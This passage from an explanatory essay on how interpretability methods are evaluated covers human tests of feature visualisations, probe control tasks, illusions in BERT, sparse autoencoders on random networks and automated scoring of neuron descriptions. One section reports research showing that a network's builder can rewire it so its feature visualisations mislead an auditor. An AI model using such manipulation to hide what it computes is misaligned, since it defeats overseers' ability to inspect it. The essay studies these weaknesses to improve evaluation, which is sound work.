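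People scored 10 points above chance without references and 17 points above chance with them, so most of the above-chance performance required no information about the unit. Simple rules did about as well. Choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object gave 63% accuracy, and so did choosing the copy in which it covered the less varied area.

Here the human prior clearly raised the score. A network that learned to label the main object in a photograph will have many units that respond to parts of that object, so a person who looks for the main object will often be right. Without the condition that had no references, a reader might have credited the visualisations with all 17 points.

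The task was imperfect because a square of fixed size can't cover every feature neatly, and because in some trials the two squares had similar effects, which made the right answer hard to find. Accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. Better visualisations may also help. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an occlusion study with 174 participants in which a newer method called MACO beat the 2017 method. But the study used units from the output layer, where each unit stands for a named class, so participants could use what they knew about the class. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports a human study in which a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, was harder to interpret than either of two convolutional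 networks.

### Nine networks and harder test images

The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues again asked people to choose between two different photographs, but on a far larger scale. It covered nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million images collected from the web. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these responses passed the quality checks.

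People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network when they had photographs as references. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all seven networks the researchers tried them on.

These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the test photographs were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the experiment with the same references but less extreme test photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activity and the matching low percentiles. Accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. With synthetic references, people scored close to chance on a harder version.

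A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than all but about 12,800 photographs in a dataset of 1.28 million. A participant who understood what the unit responds to should presumably have coped with such a small change. Units that were easy in the first version did not reliably stay easy in the harder ones, so an easy test doesn't even identify the units that people understand best.

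Moderate activity might have a different cause from high activity, which would make the references irrelevant to the harder questions. Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by plotting the activity of sample units, and found a single smooth peak with no separate cluster at the top. This makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely, but it doesn't exclude a gradual one, like the Arabic feature's drift towards other text at low activity. Either way, a description based on top-activating examples misses much of what the unit does. The experiment can't determine whether the participants misunderstood the feature or the unit had more than one.

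### What the most activating image leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a feature visualisation can be unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet, including a classifier that distinguished photographs from the synthetic images produced during optimisation with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the activity of, say, a feather unit when the input is a photograph and a doughnut unit when it is synthetic. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

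Researchers rewired a network's whole last layer to change its feature visualisations, and could even make them show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different trick made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly identical visualisations, with no loss of accuracy. Whoever built a network could therefore deceive an auditor who relied on these images.

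Few networks contain deliberate traps, so the researchers also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made a synthetic image for each class and compared the activity it caused in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Synthetic images may look like their class to a person, but they scored close to 0 against photographs of that class for the first two thirds of the network, and the scores rose only in the last third. The researchers tested one visualisation method and units in the last layer, so it is uncertain how far the result extends.

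Their theoretical argument concerns what anyone could infer from a perfect visualisation. Suppose that a person receives the images with the highest and lowest possible activation, f_max and f_min, together with those two values. With no further knowledge, they can always guess the midpoint for a new image and be wrong by at most

(f_max − f_min)/2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule for using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule, some function has exactly the same visualisation but makes the rule wrong by at least this much on some input. This holds for neural networks in general, including trained ones, and even for functions that only ever increase. The person also can't be sure whether the function's value for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

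An invented example makes this less surprising. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 on the same ideal dog's face and 0 on the same grey square. One has an activation of 0.9 for nearly every photograph of an animal, and the other has an activation of 0.1 for all of them. Their visualisations are identical, so people can't use them to tell which unit is which. To predict activations reliably, people would need to know a lot in advance about the function a unit computes, for example that it is a straight line in a single variable.

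The theorem rules out a guarantee that visualisations are reliable, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead. Borowski and colleagues found that they help people with real units. But the theorem's logic applies to any explanation that shows only extremes, including photographs, and people failed on images that were only slightly less extreme. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore, not to confirm a hypothesis, which seems about right.

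### A control with uninformative references

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the two-choice scores with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They reran the task with two networks from the 2023 study, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These photographs contain almost no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored about 50%.

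Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance. The weakly activating references were still on the screen, and people could use them to eliminate an answer. If those references include pictures of corn and one of the test photographs also shows corn, a participant can infer that the other photograph is probably the right choice without knowing what the unit responds to.

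The original accuracies were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. People could therefore get about 30% of the above-chance score for ResNet-50 (10 of 33 points) without useful examples of what activates the unit, compared with 12% for ViT-B/32. These are among the few direct estimates of inflation in human tests. They are probably closer to upper limits than exact figures, because people may rely less on elimination when they also have good examples. Knowing what fails to activate a unit is also some knowledge of the unit, though much less than knowing the feature.

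Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline from its original score and found that the ranking reversed, with the transformer about 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23 above. The reversal depends on the method of correction, because ResNet-50 started from a higher baseline and had less room to improve. As a share of the available room, the gains were nearly equal, at 57.5% (23/40) for ResNet-50 and 56.9% (26.4/46.4) for the transformer. So the control undermines the claim that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but it doesn't firmly establish the opposite.

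### Pointing, naming and confidence

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that people could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They applied them to SAE features from six vision transformers. Two were supervised networks, trained to predict human labels. The other four were foundation models, which people adapt to many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP had learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. The researchers chose features that mattered to each network's classification of the same 559 photographs.

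For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps marking where in those photographs the feature was active. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. A click on a spot with average heat scored 50, and a click on the hottest spot scored 100. In the naming task, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

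The researchers scored the descriptions for "match" and "agreement". For match, they used CLIP to measure how well a description fitted the most active parts of the nine photographs. Unrelated pairs scored about 0.19. (They call this score plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg use that word in a different sense.) For agreement, they measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. After quality checks, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

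| Network | Type | Pointing | Match | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

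All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of matching size, on pointing, match and agreement. The size of the pointing gap is less certain because the "correct" places came from a heatmap method, which is only an approximation. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, though SigLIP remained well behind. CLIP was both the scorer for the match results and one of the networks under test, which could have biased those results, but ViT-B stayed ahead of all four foundation models with six other scorers.

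People were most confident about DINOv2, yet it came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on match. Its lead in confidence was small, since the average varied by only 0.3 points across the six networks, but people's confidence did not drop where their accuracy did. Ranking the networks by how well people felt they understood them would have put one of the least interpretable first.

Confidence does sometimes predict accuracy, though. In the nine-network study by Zimmermann and colleagues, confident answers were more often correct for almost every network when the references were photographs, but for two networks at most when the references were synthetic. People can apparently judge their own accuracy much better with familiar kinds of images than with strange ones.

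This is a problem for studies that measure interpretability by opinion. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualisations of features and rated whether each was interpretable by answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". These answers are closer to confidence ratings than to predictions, and the procedure could not show when a student was confident but wrong. Prediction tests are expensive, however. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues report that evaluations of image SAEs very often use automated measures instead of people.

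### Superhuman features or scattered ones?

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may score badly because they develop "superhuman" features that work well for the task but are hard for people to understand. If so, tests with human judges would systematically undervalue the most capable networks. The suggestion is worth taking seriously, but their own results offer a more ordinary explanation.

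Locality, meaning how concentrated a network's features are in small regions of an image, best predicted the network's scores. It correlated with pointing at 0.91, with match at 0.99 and with agreement at 0.82. When a feature is active across half the image instead of on one spot, people have to guess what the active parts share. Such a feature might still represent something familiar, like the lighting of a room, that heatmaps and clicks convey badly. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on pointing.

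Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers calculated locality from the same heatmaps they used to score the clicks and crop the photographs. The nine-network study looked for a similar relationship and found no reliable one. But it tested single channels and neurons, measured concentration differently and used the two-choice task, so the results don't strictly contradict each other.

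The other predictor was agreement with people's broad categories. Researchers can measure this by asking people which of three images is the odd one out and checking whether a network groups the images the same way. On one standard dataset, this agreement correlated with all three scores at about 0.85. On a second dataset the correlations were also positive, but not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as how similar two species of butterfly are, did not predict any of the scores. This is what one would expect if people interpret features by matching them to categories they already have. It shows that a network is harder for people to interpret when it groups things differently from how they do, but not that its grouping is better, as the word "superhuman" would imply.

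If superhuman features were the cause, more capable networks should also have been harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship and conclude that capability and interpretability are independent. Six networks are too few to support that conclusion. All six correlations between interpretability and performance on image classification and segmentation were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. None was significant, so the data are compatible with either a real trade-off or no trade-off.

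The positive findings are based on the same six networks. Colin and colleagues report 27 correlations between their three scores and various properties of the networks, and one or two of these would reach the 5% threshold by chance. Six did, but these six results aren't independent because the three scores rise and fall together. After a strict correction for 27 tests, only the correlation between locality and match would remain significant. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that with so few networks, it is hard to separate properties that vary together, such as locality and agreement with human categories. Separating them would require networks trained to differ in one of these properties but not the other.

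## Can readable features in language come from the text and not from the model?

In the image experiments, people had to work out what a group of photographs had in common. Finding a common theme is easier with text, because nearly every token already means something to a reader. If a unit responds only to the token "papers", most of its top-activating examples will seem to be about documents, even if the network has learned nothing about documents.

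Heap and colleagues found a seemingly readable unit in a language model before any training. Its automated description linked it to academic papers, court documents and printed materials, but one of its three strongest examples was about abrasive papers (sandpaper). In another network with random weights, a feature was active on the token "Stark" in Starkville, the company name Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark, but its description was about people or entities with authority over something. Both networks' activations still depended on the input token, but the meaning came from the language model that wrote the descriptions.

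### Probes and random labels

Researchers met this problem earlier, when they asked whether language models represent grammar. They usually used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. For example, a probe might use the activations for a word to predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. Even if the probe is usually right, the network may not represent parts of speech.

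But the probe might have learned the answers itself. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe could learn that the activations for "walk" go with the label "verb", without using the word's role in the sentence. This probe would mislabel "walk" in "we went for a walk", but it would do well overall, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

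Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label from a set of 45 and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for instance. English grammar is no help in predicting these labels, so a probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its label. They then defined

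selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

and measured it for several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at grammar, but the second could also memorise a nonsense label for almost every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. The second probe also often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural, perhaps because of the final "s". The linear probe did this much less.

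Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use this.

They also tested an untrained network that passed ELMo's learned word vectors through random weights. The linear probe still reached 96.3%, only 0.3 points less than on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone gives little evidence that the second layer had learned anything about parts of speech. But selectivity was only 20.6 for the untrained network, because its words were easier to identify. On the second layer, the probe did just as well with less access to word identity, so it presumably relied more on information that ELMo had drawn from context.

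*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this measure because the control task gives each word only one label, while an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The paper argues that this makes the task unlike language and rewards memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. It scored 74.48% on the random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. I would treat a selectivity of 26 as a warning that a probe able to memorise the vocabulary can score well even if the network encodes no grammar. I would not read it as an amount of grammar, since it is the difference between scores on two unlike tasks.

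The shortcut can also be a state's position in the text rather than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers compared each probe with one trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts, which position cannot explain. But the researchers could design this control only because they had already identified the shortcut.

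### One neuron, four text collections

A probe starts with a property someone has chosen. Someone reading top-activating examples instead works out the property from the examples, so the answer can depend on which texts they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* studied this in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Neuron 221 seemed to detect song titles in one collection of texts and historical events in another. It had a third apparent meaning in novels, where the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

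The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. The researchers used the last layer, where a list of 768 numbers represents each sentence. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that scored highest for a neuron, others contained those that scored highest for a random direction in the same 768-dimensional space, and the rest were random sentences from one collection. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether the sentences were random.

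| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 48% | 38% |

At least one annotator found a pattern in 52% of the random sets, so annotators sometimes see patterns in noise. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6. But both annotators agreed on a pattern far more often for neurons than for random sentences, and the patterns covered more of the ten sentences (6.8 on average, against 5.1), so most of the patterns were really in the text. They weren't evidence of what the neuron does, because a random direction produced them equally often, and the same neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

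The researchers explain this by where BERT places sentences. It puts similar ones close together, so questions about song lyrics form one cluster and sentences about battles form another. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could usually tell which collection a sentence came from. The sentences in a collection that lie furthest out in any given direction are likely to be close together and therefore similar. The top ten will then share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. In another collection, different sentences lie furthest out in the same direction, so the top ten will share a different topic.

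The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two matched more closely for directions that annotators found meaningful (0.026 on the researchers' scale) than for the others (0.010). Unusual sentences also contributed to the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left those sentences out.

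BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning. For each neuron, the researchers divided each of four collections of sentences into five groups by activation, and checked whether the frequency of a given token rose or fell steadily from group to group. In a single collection, chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of pairs of neurons and tokens. The researchers found one for 23–30% of pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. Chance would produce far fewer than 1.9% in all four, so some trends are general, but only about one in fourteen of the trends in a typical collection appeared in all of them.

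Using more varied text helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its prompts from The Pile, a mixture of many smaller collections. It argues that a neuron's behaviour means more when it is consistent across at least two of them, but acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Mixing collections also doesn't help with a unit that tracks a single token, because "papers" is the same token in a novel and in an encyclopaedia.

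### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Random directions in BERT still benefit from BERT's training, which placed similar sentences close together. To find out how much readable structure there is without training, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia models, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The versions differ in their embeddings, the vectors a model first assigns to tokens, and in all their other weights.

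| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random |
| Fully randomised | Random, but fixed for each token | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New noise each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the two randomised versions, the new weights had the same average and spread as the learned ones. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to predict which marked tokens the feature was active on. In the largest model they tested, the trained and random versions scored about equally well, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random versions scored relatively badly in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues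 that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

The most informative comparison is between the fully randomised version and the noise control. The fully randomised version scored well even though it has learned nothing. It still gives "papers" the same vector every time the word occurs. The noise control keeps all of its learned weights except the embeddings, but it gives "papers" a different vector each time, and it didn't score well. A good score therefore required a consistent connection between tokens and activations, but not learning. The comparison doesn't show that training contributes nothing, because a trained network that receives noise isn't working normally.

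The researchers did find a measure that separates the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature, they calculated how its total activation in the top examples was divided among different tokens. If a share pₜ of the activation falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early to the later layers, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise across layers.

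High entropy indicates meaning only when combined with a high score, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. In the random networks, features that were active on many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained network also had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. An average score doesn't show this difference, because a hundred single-token features can score as well as a hundred abstract ones.

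Heap and colleagues caution that the SAEs may not have been wrong about the random networks. Suppose that a token's vector x is a mixture of a few underlying features z, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of those features. A layer of random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the directions, but the same few features are active. An SAE that recovers z from that layer has found real structure, but the structure was already in the input. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, which in small simulations seemed to preserve the structure or even make it sparser. The researchers don't settle which effect matters more in language models. Language may also be a favourable case, because many concepts occur rarely and have their own words. In models of chess games, random weights gave much worse features.

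The randomised control therefore estimates how good a score one can get from the text alone. It doesn't estimate how often a judge sees patterns where there are none, because a random language model still has patterns. If a trained model scores no better, its features may still be accurate, but the score is no evidence that training produced them.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the difference between spelling and meaning without random networks. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point, and checked which features reappeared. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the descriptions of features that almost never reappeared and 11.3% of the descriptions of features that almost always did. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable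 ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many because unstable features are active less often. Features that follow fragments of spelling therefore seem to be less reproducible and less important on average. But some stable features also respond to a single word, so stability can't establish that a feature captures more than the text itself.

### Random directions in a trained network

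Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder contains the features' directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of the open model Gemma 2 2B. In the first version, they fixed the directions at random values. In the second, the directions could move but had to stay near their random starting points (cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). In the third, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could change only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature became active.

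A language model tested each description by using it to tell 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that didn't. Its accuracy was about 0.87 for the SAE whose directions stayed near random and 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also used three measures that don't involve reading descriptions. They measured how well the SAE reconstructed the activations and how well the best single feature identified a concept, such as positive sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. They also tested whether changing features could edit one fact without disturbing others, for instance by changing the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while leaving its answer for the language spoken there as French.

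| SAE | Reconstruction | Best single feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained SAEs, but the table supports a weaker claim. An SAE with completely random directions is much worse at reconstruction and clearly worse at editing, and no single baseline does well on everything. The high score for the best single feature is also less impressive than it looks, because among tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

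The best baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r can have the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to r. If u is a real feature of the model, the new direction has a similarity of 0.6 to that feature, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, but this doesn't rule out a partial match. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which by the same reasoning allows a similarity of only about 0.3. The editing score fell slightly, to 0.68, and the score for the best single feature fell to 0.64.

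More importantly for readability, the encoder in that baseline could learn. A feature's description depends on when the feature is active, which the encoder determines, and not on its direction in the decoder. So it isn't surprising that features with nearly random directions could have sensible descriptions. The third version is a better test, because its activity patterns were close to random. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7, which resembles the BERT result, in which random directions in a trained space picked out sentences with a common topic. But most of its features did not score well, so the description score does detect some of what SAE training adds.

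Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right. A fully trained SAE might have found much better features than the baseline, but a difference between 0.87 and 0.90 would be poor evidence of that.

### Comparing with a random network instead of with chance

More generally, the choice of baseline matters because a result can be far above chance but not far above what the same method finds in a random network. Méloux and colleagues point out that correcting for multiple comparisons does not resolve these harder cases.

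They propose a test. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to B copies with random weights, and counts the number k of random copies that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test can require fairly little compute.

Méloux and colleagues applied it to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. In the first experiment, probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative from BERT's activations. They did much better than random guessing at every layer, but at no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks. Words such as "wonderful" or "boring" can help a probe classify a review even when the network's weights are random. This probe's accuracy is therefore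 not good evidence that BERT represents sentiment. BERT may still represent it, and its advantage over the random networks did tend to grow in the later layers.

The second experiment tested parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information. Much of that information is already available from the tokens and remains after passing through random layers, so the test measures what the trained model adds.

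The third experiment gave a more positive result for the trained model. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. In the random copies, which kept the learned embeddings, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's layers did better than the random copies and were clearly ahead by the end. Because the random copies had learned embeddings, the comparison measures only what the later layers add. Testing whether the model learned any geography would require a copy with random embeddings.

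### Explanations that fit equally well

Even a result that beats every random network may have more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. One explanation is that A carries the information, another is that B does, and a third is that both do. Each correctly predicts the output for every input. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't narrow these to one, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple.

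An experiment can settle it. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, but the "only B" explanation predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out "only A" in the same way. The right experiment is obvious in this network, but in a large one, finding an experiment that separates the explanations may be the hardest part.

Descriptions of text features have a similar problem. "Responds to the token 'papers'" and "responds to documents" agree on most sentences that contain the word. They differ on sandpaper and on sentences about documents that never use the word "papers". Translation is an especially good test because it keeps the meaning but changes most of the tokens. The coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues found to be active in German and Japanese passes this test. Even an untrained network might have produced a feature like their other one, which was also active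 on "coffin".

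## What do automated scores measure, and what can earn them?

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random language models using automated scores. In this kind of scoring, a language model predicts a feature's activity from a description of the feature, and the description scores highly if the predictions are good.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline. They ran 10 million tokens of text through an open model and recorded when each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they showed another model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens emphasised, and asked for a short description. A scorer then used the description to try to identify which passages in a mixed set activated the feature. Describing a million features this way would cost about $200. The research group EleutherAI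 had estimated that earlier methods would cost roughly $200,000 for 1.5 million features.

The choice of passages affects the description before any scoring begins. When Paulo and colleagues used only the most active passages, the descriptions were often concise and specific but missed much of the features' weaker activity. When they sampled evenly from every level of activity, some descriptions became too broad to be useful.

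### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the oldest of the three main scoring methods, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

where ā and p̄ are averages over all tokens. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so only the pattern counts.

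Paulo and colleagues argue that the exact level of activity matters less than whether the feature is active at all, since an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text. Their detection method asks the scorer whether a whole passage activates the feature. Fuzzing works on single tokens. The scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. In active passages the marks show where the feature was active, and in inactive passages they fall on arbitrary tokens. A common score for both methods is

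balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages answered "yes" + share of inactive passages answered "no")

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accuracy on active passages and accuracy on inactive ones, because test sets often contain more of one than the other. Guessing gives 0.5. With 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones, a scorer that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

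Suppose a scorer tests the description "harbours and shipping" on unit 212, the invented unit that responds to the word "port" in any sense.

| Passage | Marked token | Unit active? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockworkers closed the port of Rotterdam | port | Yes | Yes |
| The damaged trawler returned to port | port | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya opened a new port on the coast | port | Yes | Yes |
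| Plug the cable into the USB port | port | Yes | No |
| He poured a glass of port after dinner | port | Yes | No |
| The yacht lay in the marina | marina | No | Yes |
| The committee will meet on Tuesday | will | No | No |
| She painted the kitchen yellow | kitchen | No | No |
| Prices rose again in March | again | No | No |
| His brother teaches chemistry | teaches | No | No |

The scorer gets three of the five active passages right and four of the five inactive ones, so the balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.6 + 0.8) = 0.7. If the active passages had all come from shipping news and the inactive ones had included no marina passage, the same wrong description would have scored 1.

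Detection and fuzzing can also disagree. Suppose a feature is active on "the", but only in legal documents, and its description is just "the word 'the'". The description does well at fuzzing, because the marked token is "the" in every active passage and usually something else in the others. It fails at detection, because nearly every passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

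### GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced simulation scoring. GPT-4 described each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then predicted each neuron's activity from that description. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the work, GPT-4 wrote each description from the 20 passages, out of 50,000, that most activated the neuron. Because neurons are rarely active, the researchers also calculated scores on a mix of top-activating and random passages.

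They had a more demanding measure too. They replaced the neuron's activity with GPT-4's predictions while GPT-2 was running, and measured how far GPT-2's output moved from normal. They compared this with the shift from setting the neuron to its average value:

ablation score = 1 − (shift with predicted activity) / (shift with average activity)

A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as the real activity, and 0 means they are no better than a constant. Computing this score took a lot of resources, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which seemed a reasonable substitute.

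OpenAI's announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting ones. Scores were lower for neurons in larger models. GPT-4's descriptions improved when it was asked to generate possible counterexamples and revise each description based on how the neuron responded to them.

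The researchers also paid contractors to write and evaluate descriptions. GPT-4 was worse than people both at writing descriptions and at predicting activity from them. But people preferred the descriptions with higher scores. This was a useful check, because one copy of GPT-4 might have written descriptions that helped another copy predict activity but made no sense to a reader.

These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest, because models have improved a lot since 2023. A year later, EleutherAI reported that language models' descriptions resembled people's. Comparing models with people also can't show what both miss. OpenAI acknowledged that neurons might represent "single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". Such a neuron would get a low score, as would a neuron with no structure.

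One of their experiments shows how a search for high scores can favour familiar features. The researchers started from random directions in one layer and adjusted each direction to make GPT-4's description of it predict its activity better. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score was 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons in that layer. The procedure may well have found real features that were spread over many neurons. But it selected directions that GPT-4 could easily describe, so the 0.718 doesn't measure how much of the layer GPT-4 could describe.

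### Errors that a high score can hide

Standard test sets are bad at catching descriptions that predict activity where the unit is inactive. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives a simple example, in which a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong. Bills and colleagues tested each description on five top-activating passages and five random ones. The top passages all contain "2000", so the error can show up only if a random passage happens to contain "2001". If a fraction q of passages do, the chance of this is

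1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

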